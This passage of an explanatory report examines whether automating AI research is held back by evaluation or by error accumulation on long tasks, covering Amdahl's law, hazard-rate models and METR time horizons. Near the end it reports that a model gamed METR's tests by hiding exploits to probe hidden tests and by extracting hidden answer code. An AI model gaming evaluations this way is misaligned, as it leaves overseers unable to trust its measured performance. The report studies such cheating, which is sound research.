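# Is automated AI research limited by evaluation or by reliability on long tasks?

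## What it means for AI research to be held back by evaluation or by reliability

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI systems. That work includes engineering (writing code, keeping experiments running, fixing what breaks) and science (picking questions, designing experiments, interpreting results). AI systems now do a great deal of the engineering and much less of the science, and people who study the field disagree about why.

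One explanation is that research is hard to judge. If nobody can tell quickly and cheaply whether a result is good, developers cannot train a system to produce good results, and the system cannot tell when it has produced one. The other explanation is that research projects are long. A system that rarely makes a mistake in an hour of work may make several in a month, and one bad mistake early on can invalidate all the later work that depends on it.

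An agent is an AI model that acts in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and the web. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, memory and instructions and runs its loop of actions. A verifier is any procedure for checking whether a step or a result is right, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark score or an expert's review. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need.

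### The research loop

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI. They described a cycle in which a hypothesis leads to an experiment, the experiment produces a result, and the result leads to another hypothesis. Epoch AI's later *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the tasks in more detail and divides the cycle into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

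A researcher might suspect that a language model would learn better from text without near-duplicate pages. The researcher first has to choose this question over twenty others. Nothing checks that choice, and if it was a poor one, the researcher may find out months later or never. The researcher then designs an experiment that trains two small models differing only in the filtering, repeats each run from several random starting points, and tests all the models on text they have not seen. Next, someone writes the filter and the training script. Software tests catch some bugs, but they might miss a filter that keeps the worse copy of each page. The runs take days, and somebody has to notice if one stalls. If the filtered model scores half a point higher, the gain may be real, or it may come from luck in the starting points or a change in the mix of subjects that happens to suit the test. Depending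 on how the researcher interprets the result, they drop the idea, repeat the experiment or pay for a full-scale trial.

Difficulty of evaluation would mostly affect the two ends of this loop, which are choosing the question and interpreting that half point. Unreliability would mostly affect the middle, where a mistake in any of the many small steps of building and running can spoil the result without stopping the program. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a forum post from summer 2026, tested whether 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could reproduce a published experiment in which two programs argue before a judge about which digit an image shows. One program lies, and the judge sees only six pixels. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote versions that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which makes the two programs cooperate instead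 of compete.

A bug or an odd result starts a smaller loop of guesses and tests inside the larger one. One of Owen's interviewees expected about five rounds of debugging for a single fairly complex method.

### How a slow step sets the pace

Either limit, if it is real, acts as a bottleneck: a part of the process that stays slow while the rest speeds up. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect. Let f be the fraction of the original working time that agents take over, and s the factor by which they speed that fraction up. Then

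speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The first term in the denominator is the time people still need, and the second is the time the agents need. If agents do 80% of the work 100 times faster, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, and the work as a whole goes 4.8 times faster. Making the agents another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only to 4.98, and infinitely fast agents would raise it only to 5. Automating 95% of the work, with agents at the original speed, gives a speedup of 16.8.

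*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from August 2026, uses Amdahl's law to argue that, if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of the parts that suit AI would speed up the whole only a little. The overall speedup depends on f, the share of the work that is automated. If f is 50%, agents that work a hundred times faster about double the overall pace. If f is 80%, they nearly quintuple it, which is a substantial gain.

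The formula probably overstates how much agents help, though, for two reasons. First, all four of Owen's interviewees who brought up reliability said that somebody has to inspect an unreliable system's work. If inspection takes a quarter of the time that doing the work by hand would have taken, it adds another 0.2 to the denominator in the 80% case, and the speedup falls from 4.8 to about 2.5. Second, Amdahl's law counts hours, and Owen's interviewees said that planning and forming hypotheses takes little dedicated time but matters a great deal. Measured in hours, an agent that did everything except choose the questions would look like nearly complete automation. If it also chose the questions, and chose them badly, the project would move quickly but produce nothing of value.

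The value of f can also change. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants discussed several scenarios, including one based on Amdahl's law. In another, faster progress soon removes the bottleneck itself. In a third, automation continually leads to new kinds of necessary work that only people can do.

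### The two limits

The evaluation limit is the hypothesis that the main obstacle to automating AI research is the difficulty of telling whether research has made progress. The reliability limit is the hypothesis that the main obstacle is errors that accumulate over long tasks. Hardly anyone denies that both difficulties exist, so the disagreement is about which matters more. A fair way to compare them is to ask how much removing one would help if the other stayed. If the evaluation hypothesis is right, for example, giving today's agents a perfect judge of research would bring full automation closer than cutting their error rate to a tenth.

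Poor evaluation can hold back AI research both when a model is being trained and when it is working on a task. In training, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good outcomes) needs some way to decide when to give the reward. During a task, an agent that can run a test can see what failed and try again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from spring 2026 about software engineering (SWE), argues that easy checking helps in both cases. The post ranks tasks in three tiers: those an agent can check for itself, those that only the developer can check during training, and those that are harder to check at all. It places the big drop in performance between the first tier and the second. If so, the ability to check while working matters more than the reward signal. But the ranking is one practitioner's impression from running agents, and nobody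 has measured the gaps.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that once agents can try many ideas cheaply, the core bottleneck in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, could become evaluation rather than generation. Evaluation here means making sure the experiments are sound enough to trust. For its own trial, Anthropic deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score.

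"Evaluation" in that sense means judging a piece of research. In the field, the word more often means measuring what an AI system can do, which is how Owen uses it when discussing benchmarks. The two senses are easy to confuse because AI research often produces a model, so judging the research includes measuring the model. But the evaluation limit concerns judgments such as which of five proposed research programmes deserves a year of work, and a laboratory could measure its models very well and still be unable to make them.

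The two limits are also connected. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that one can judge research by its output or by the process that produced it. A worker with a good record earns some trust for results that nobody can check directly, so a more reliable agent is also, to some extent, easier to evaluate. Conversely, every negative result from an unreliable agent is ambiguous. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and test it. If the code does not compile and the agent reports that the task failed, it is unclear whether the method does not work or the agent made a mistake.

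A task can also look impossible to evaluate only because the attempts are still too poor. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* scored every attempt at the digit experiment against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed on a pass-or-fail basis, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far off that a checker could not have told them apart. This is a reason not to treat "unverifiable" as a fixed property of a task. It applies less easily to new research, because the digit experiment had already been published and someone could write the 14 requirements from the paper.

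### Where the hypotheses disagree

| Observation | If evaluation is the main limit | If reliability is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks with a good verifier | Agents succeed even when the work would take a person months | Success falls off steeply with length |
| Short tasks without a verifier | Agents do badly even on an hour's work | Agents do about as well as on other short tasks |
| A better checker for the same agent | Many more projects succeed | Little changes, unless the checker catches slips along the way |
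| A steadier agent with the same checker | Projects run longer but reach no better conclusions | Many more projects succeed |

The first row is hard to interpret because a test suite that an agent can run every few minutes both checks whether the final product is good and lets the agent catch mistakes before they spread. Success on a long task of this kind shows that a verifier can make up for unreliability, but the agent may not have been reliable without one.

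A task's total length can also be misleading. Redwood Research estimated that on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, the 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer than on the standard task suite of METR, the nonprofit behind the measure, and lies somewhere between a month and several years of human work. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* objected that these jobs are long only in total, and considered how long each person would need to work if a relay of people, each knowing little about the rest of the project, were to finish it. For reimplementing a program against existing tests, the answer is perhaps a few days or a week, because each person can pick one failing test and fix it. The post's author broadly agreed. The reliability limit concerns long tasks that are single coherent pieces of work and do not split into independent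 parts, so completing many small repairs does not test it.

According to a footnote in the same post, a 50% success rate mostly reflects variation between tasks, some of which the agent can do and some of which it can't, and to a lesser degree random failure. This matters for interpreting any success rate quoted for long tasks. If failures came from accumulated slips, they should look more random, and an agent that failed a task should sometimes succeed when given it again.

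Counting failures by type won't settle the question either, because even tiny projects produce failures of both evaluation and reliability. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a test, repeated periodically with new models, in which the model redoes an old workshop paper. The project takes about 500 lines of code, and its program evolves 3D shapes to match a word. The models still follow wrong tracks while debugging, or adopt false assumptions to get around a failure. They are also poor at judging the finished shapes by eye.

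Larger studies support different answers. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 long AI research and development tasks and found that current models differ more in reliability than in peak performance. But the factor that most separates models may not be the one that limits them all. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two cases are thin evidence, but the result is what one would expect if judgment fails before execution does.

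### Why forecasters care

Many experts expect that fully automating AI research would speed up AI progress enormously, because the improved systems would do the next round of research. Forecasters usually estimate when this will happen by extending a trend, often the time horizon. The scenario *AI 2027* extended it to date the arrival of "superhuman coders". If reliability is the main limit, the time horizon is close to the right trend to extrapolate, since longer horizons mean agents are completing longer work without fatal errors. If evaluation is the main limit, horizons could reach months on automatically scored tasks while people still did the judging. Epoch AI raises this worry about its own field, noting that the benchmarks behind the measure leave out work such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

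Toner and colleagues likewise list long tasks and "messy" tasks, whose success is hard to measure, as separate hurdles. They doubt that new data will bring the camps together soon, because each has a ready account of why contrary evidence is temporary. Some of the quarrel is also about definitions. In a forum exchange about *AI 2027*, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant noted that its milestones can be read as statements about the weakest capability: a superhuman coder has to beat human engineers at every engineering task, including whichever one is the bottleneck. On that reading a forecast for the milestone has already allowed for the slow step. (Computing power is a third candidate for the slow step, and a separate argument.)

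In 2024, four of Owen's eight interviewees already named reliability as an obstacle, four named open-ended planning, three the use of long contexts, and two each deep reasoning and novelty. All eight expected the next five years of automation to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. They seem to have been right that implementation would come first, but most seem to have underestimated the pace. Only the two most optimistic thought that within five years agents would implement and run experiments from a plain description.

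In autumn 2025, as The Information reported, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works under human direction and can handle "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki reported a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development.

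The definition of an intern specifies "well-defined" work, which removes most of the evaluation problem because someone else has already decided what would count as an answer. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. Reliability is also unsolved. Over the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That figure includes both fixing an agent's bug and telling the agent that its result is not worth pursuing, and the two hypotheses differ on which kind of intervention will be harder to eliminate.

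## How small error rates add up over a long task

The reliability hypothesis gets most of its force from a short calculation. Suppose that a task has n steps and that each one goes wrong with probability e, the per-step error rate. Suppose also that failures are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely, and that any single failure ruins the task. The agent then succeeds only by getting every step right, and the chance of that is

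P(success) = (1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. Someone who watched it for only ten steps might think it was nearly ready to work alone.

The algebra is undisputed, but each premise is open to doubt. Real tasks may not divide into steps that all have to succeed. The error rate may change during a task, errors may cluster, and an agent may notice a mistake and fix it.

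### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, made the best-known version of the argument on 24 March 2023 at a public NYU debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). He was criticizing autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and choose each based on the tokens before it. His formula gives the probability that an answer is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers and n is the length of the answer. LeCun repeated the formula a year later in his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

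A long answer is unlikely to be fully correct unless e, the error rate per token, is very small. Miranda (2026) calculated in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a fully correct answer falls to half after about 70 tokens at a 1% error rate, and after about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text, at 0.1%. Agents now complete software projects much longer than a page, so either the error rate per token is much lower than these rates or many wrong tokens do no lasting harm. We can't tell which from success rates alone.

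*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that it is a strong assumption that errors are independent, and that the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might instead gravitate back towards the truth. The token is also an awkward unit for counting errors, because a correct proof can be worded in many ways and most tokens in it involve no decision that could make it wrong. For a research agent, an action or an inference is a more natural step.

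### Ord's half-life model

Even actions are hard to count, since editing a file could be one step or ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by measuring tasks in human working time, as METR does. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task, if it has not failed yet, is always the same. Success then halves over every stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive isotope does:

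S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the time a human would need and T50 is the 50% time horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. This is the compounding formula with task length measured in human time instead of steps. If every minute of human work contains r steps, then n = rt, and T50 = ln(0.5) / (r × ln(1 − e)). The predicted success rate is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

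Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p gives the horizon at that rate:

T_p = T50 × log2(1/p)

For p = 80% the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord combined the model with METR's original finding that horizons double every seven months, and estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

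Under this model, an agent with a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes has about a 26% chance of failing in each hour of work. To have an even chance of finishing a month-long research project of 160 working hours, its hourly chance of failing would have to be only 0.4%. For a 99% chance of finishing, it would have to be about 1 in 16,000.

Ord fitted his curve to the results of six agents on METR's first suite of 170 tasks. It matched the data roughly as well as METR's own curve, though it has one adjustable parameter and METR's has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25. Ord's curve predicts 0.32, a difference he considered within the noise. But a good fit is weak evidence for a curve, because quite different curves look alike in the middle of the range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty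 on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay with METR's method on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two methods ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### Testing the model on GPT-5

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, as first published, was about 25 minutes, but Ord's model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, predicts 44 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore less dependable on short tasks than the model would predict from its performance on long ones.

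One model's gap might be chance, though. The forum thread *tdko's shortform* quotes a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon, and Ord's prediction of 44 minutes is well inside it. METR's curve fitting may also have contributed to the gap. METR assumes that success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, or 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β), where a larger β means a steeper drop. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values. Too strong a penalty tends to flatten such a curve, which would lower the 80% horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted METR's published runs and got a β of 1.11 for GPT-5, which would put the 80% horizon at about 39 minutes, much nearer to Ord's prediction. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger suite, which raised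 GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214.

GPT-5's results on individual tasks are harder to reconcile with the simple model. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length had the same constant hazard, GPT-5 would have had between a 40% and a 63% chance of success on each attempt at any of these. METR normally runs each task six times, and the outcomes should then all be the same on only about 3% to 7% of tasks, but they were all the same on about two thirds.

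The same pattern appears across models. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This supports Redwood Research's suspicion that a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do. Six successful runs can't show that an agent will always succeed at a task, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed in all six about half the time. But the third that always failed is a problem for the reliability hypothesis, because the agent probably lacked some ability the task required, or made the same mistake at the same place each time.

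### Do hazard rates fall as a task goes on?

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reported a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve. This adds a parameter k to the half-life model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and changed little as models improved. For the people who attempted METR's tasks, k was about 0.37.

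The curves differ most at the extremes. The table applies three of them to an agent with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 9-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic, β = 1 | 34 minutes | 83 seconds | 20% |

Epoch AI noted in 2025 that, on METR's curve, the horizon at a 99% success rate is roughly a hundred times shorter than at 50%. In the fits that Ord compared, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and the data did not show which was right. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

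People's results depart from a constant hazard even more than Ord's first paper suggested. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give 0.4%, not the 6.25% Ord stated. People may be better at repairing early mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human curve combines people of differing ability, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

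That last point also applies to AI agents, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 10 hours. Its average success rate will be 59% on one-hour tasks, 47% on two-hour tasks and 38% on four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 59% at one hour would give 35% at two and 12% at four. The agent's hazard is constant within each task, but the pooled curve makes it appear to fall after the first hour, because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly of the easier kind.

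Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proved that any curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or even from a mixture in which every task's hazard rises. A Weibull fit with k = 0.6 therefore shows only that k within tasks is 0.6 or more. It is not evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, so the data do not require Ord's withdrawal of the constant hazard.

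Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row as to complete one task four times as long. The length at which it has an even chance of four successes in four should then be a quarter of its usual horizon. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. Zhao cites fits by Merlet Echavarría in which that length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual horizon. Taken at face value, this means that hazards rise during a task. In Zhao's own analysis of METR's larger suite, nine of ten frontier models had estimates that indicated a rising hazard, with intervals that excluded a constant one. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed and timed, this was true of none of the ten.

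The hazard may also appear to rise because long tasks are harder from the start. Comparing a four-hour task with a one-hour task as if the first hour were the same assumes that the early steps are equally difficult in both. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains of 24 steps, eight times each, and then did the same with those chains extended to 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the chain continued. The success rate of a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the instructions caused most of Qwen3-8B's decline and about half of gpt-oss-20b's.

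These results come from small models on an artificial exercise, so the size of the effect may not carry over to research. But they undermine the idea that an agent has a constant error rate per step, which a forecaster could measure on short tasks and use to predict success on long ones. They also suggest that restarting from a correct intermediate result could help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. In real work, someone or something would have to verify the intermediate result first.

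### What a small gain in accuracy buys

The compounding formula can also support optimism. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to one half gives the number of steps at which an agent has an even chance:

n50 = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

If errors are independent, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 0.5% the figure is 138 steps, and at 0.1% it is 693. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, but on a test of single steps the same improvement, from 99% to 99.5% accuracy, looks like a plateau.

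Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this result to argue that short benchmarks can make progress appear to slow down while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially. For horizons to double every seven months, the error rate only has to halve every seven months, and each halving is a smaller absolute improvement than the last. (The same arithmetic means that if the error rate ever stops falling, the horizon stops growing.)

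They then measured how long models can carry out a task correctly when it requires no planning or outside knowledge. A model received a dictionary that gave a number between −99 and 99 for each five-letter word in a set. At each turn it got a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Without intermediate reasoning, however, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that fall would have taken 69 turns.

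To find out why the error rate was rising, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that a long input alone reduces accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. Planting mistakes in the record lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and more mistakes lowered it more, even in the largest models. The researchers called this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors after seeing its own earlier ones. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text the way it began.

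Self-conditioning violates the compounding formula's assumption that errors are independent, but it does not make the formula too optimistic. If the first error is fatal, later errors do not change the outcome. They matter when the first error could have been corrected, because self-conditioning makes the agent less reliable while it tries to recover.

"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the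 compounding formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step, and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900.

Careless execution at a rate of one error in 10,000 steps probably doesn't explain why agents fail half of all two-hour programming tasks, because few such tasks can involve thousands of steps that must all go right. Either the steps in real work are much harder than looking up a number and adding it, or agents mostly fail for other reasons, such as choosing a bad approach. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their exercise is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They read published records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they note that such judgments are subjective.

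### Models of 2026

Recent tests use more realistic tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 tasks in which an agent configures and repairs real software by typing commands. Most have six segments, each with an automatic check, and a run ends at the first segment it fails. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best of six models, passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest, passed 74%. Over six segments, those rates compound to completion rates of 47% and 16%, so the best model would finish nearly three times as many tasks as the weakest.

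These figures don't test the compounding formula, because the researchers used a geometric mean, which reproduces the overall result by definition. Their data do show that, as with GPT-5, much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks. Each of the six models tried each task twice. If every task had been equally hard, all twelve attempts should have failed on fewer than one task in a hundred. But all twelve failed on 29 of the 90 tasks that have results for all six models.

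Huang and colleagues also clarified what should count as a step. They distinguished a task's work (the number of operations it needs) from its depth (the number of times an agent must read one command's result before choosing the next). Long tasks are often shallow. Among automatically generated tasks from earlier collections, 94% of those their main test model could solve needed at most three rounds of commands. In two collections that people had written or reviewed, deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after controlling for work, while tasks with much work but little depth were no harder than others. So the n in the formula seems to be closer to the number of dependent decisions than the number of operations. Research is probably deep, since each experiment depends on the outcome of the one before.

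Ord's model uses human working time, which is a looser stand-in for n. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that working time predicts a task's difficulty for AI well on METR's suite, but not evenly across the scale, so an increase in horizon between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't mean the same as an increase elsewhere.

Current models also do worse on other benchmarks as steps are added. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate chains of physical events in three dimensions. On one type of task, the scores of GPT-6 Astra, and of Fable 5.1 with the Claude Code scaffold, fell to about a fifth of their short-chain level by 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra declined least with a different scaffold, Codex CLI, so the rate of decline depends on more than the model. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 32 of 77 tasks, and several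 weaker models earned substantial partial credit on tasks they did not finish. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but so would tasks that each contain one part beyond the model's ability.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that independent compounding of errors is a useful null model but not an established law. The likely alternative is no less of a problem, because runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and researchers can't yet predict which. This pattern fits the unanimous results in METR's data, and it would make it hard to infer an agent's chances on a six-month project from its average error rate.

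These experiments can't settle whether every failure is fatal, because most of them assume it in their design. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed from its first wrong total, and Huang and colleagues stop at the first failed segment. Miranda proposes fitting a rival model in which an agent that has made an error has some chance of recovering at each step. Even a modest chance of recovery would make long tasks much more feasible than (1 − e)^n implies. In research, that chance surely varies with the kind of error. A crash prints a message and the agent can fix it within minutes, while test data that leaked into the training set may go unnoticed until someone tries to repeat the result.

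## How long a task AI systems complete, on benchmarks and in laboratory work

Most of the evidence about long tasks comes from METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR post that announced the measure, described something like the reliability limit, observing that agents seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. By November 2026 the best models could finish benchmark tasks that take a person about a working week. That month OpenAI published success rates for research tasks that its own staff give to agents, and those rates imply a 50% horizon of about two hours. Both figures describe 2026 models, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks and from how people judge the results.

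### From timed experts to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed while checking the task.

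An agent then attempts every task six times. Software and human reviewers search the runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, and METR rescores those runs. It then fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance p of success on a task that would take a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

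T_p = T50 × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At p = 50% the fraction in brackets is 1, so the horizon is T50. At p = 80% the fraction is a quarter, so with β = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. The same agent succeeds on 20% of 16-hour tasks. A smaller β flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon even if T50 stays the same. With β = 0.66, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, or half an hour for an agent with the same four-hour T50.

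Nothing in the method explains why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* calls the logistic curve a convenient functional form, as opposed to an account of how a model's reasoning degrades on harder problems. (The half-life model does offer such an account, and the data fit it only in part.)

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The human times are for people new to the work, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would probably need less time, which matters when comparing these tasks with a laboratory researcher's own.

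### Why the January 2026 suite ran out

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a scoring function had errors or a task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR measured how long humans took for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

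| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the task suite was nearly saturated. Cotra reports that it had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To estimate the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, few tasks are above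 that length, so the data give a fair lower bound but almost no upper bound.

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

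Another problem appeared the same month, when METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had chosen tasks that a program can score, but it still faced a form of the evaluation problem when it used them to measure reliability. Longer tasks won't fix that by themselves, since they also give an agent more opportunities to look for shortcuts.

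### The November 2026 update

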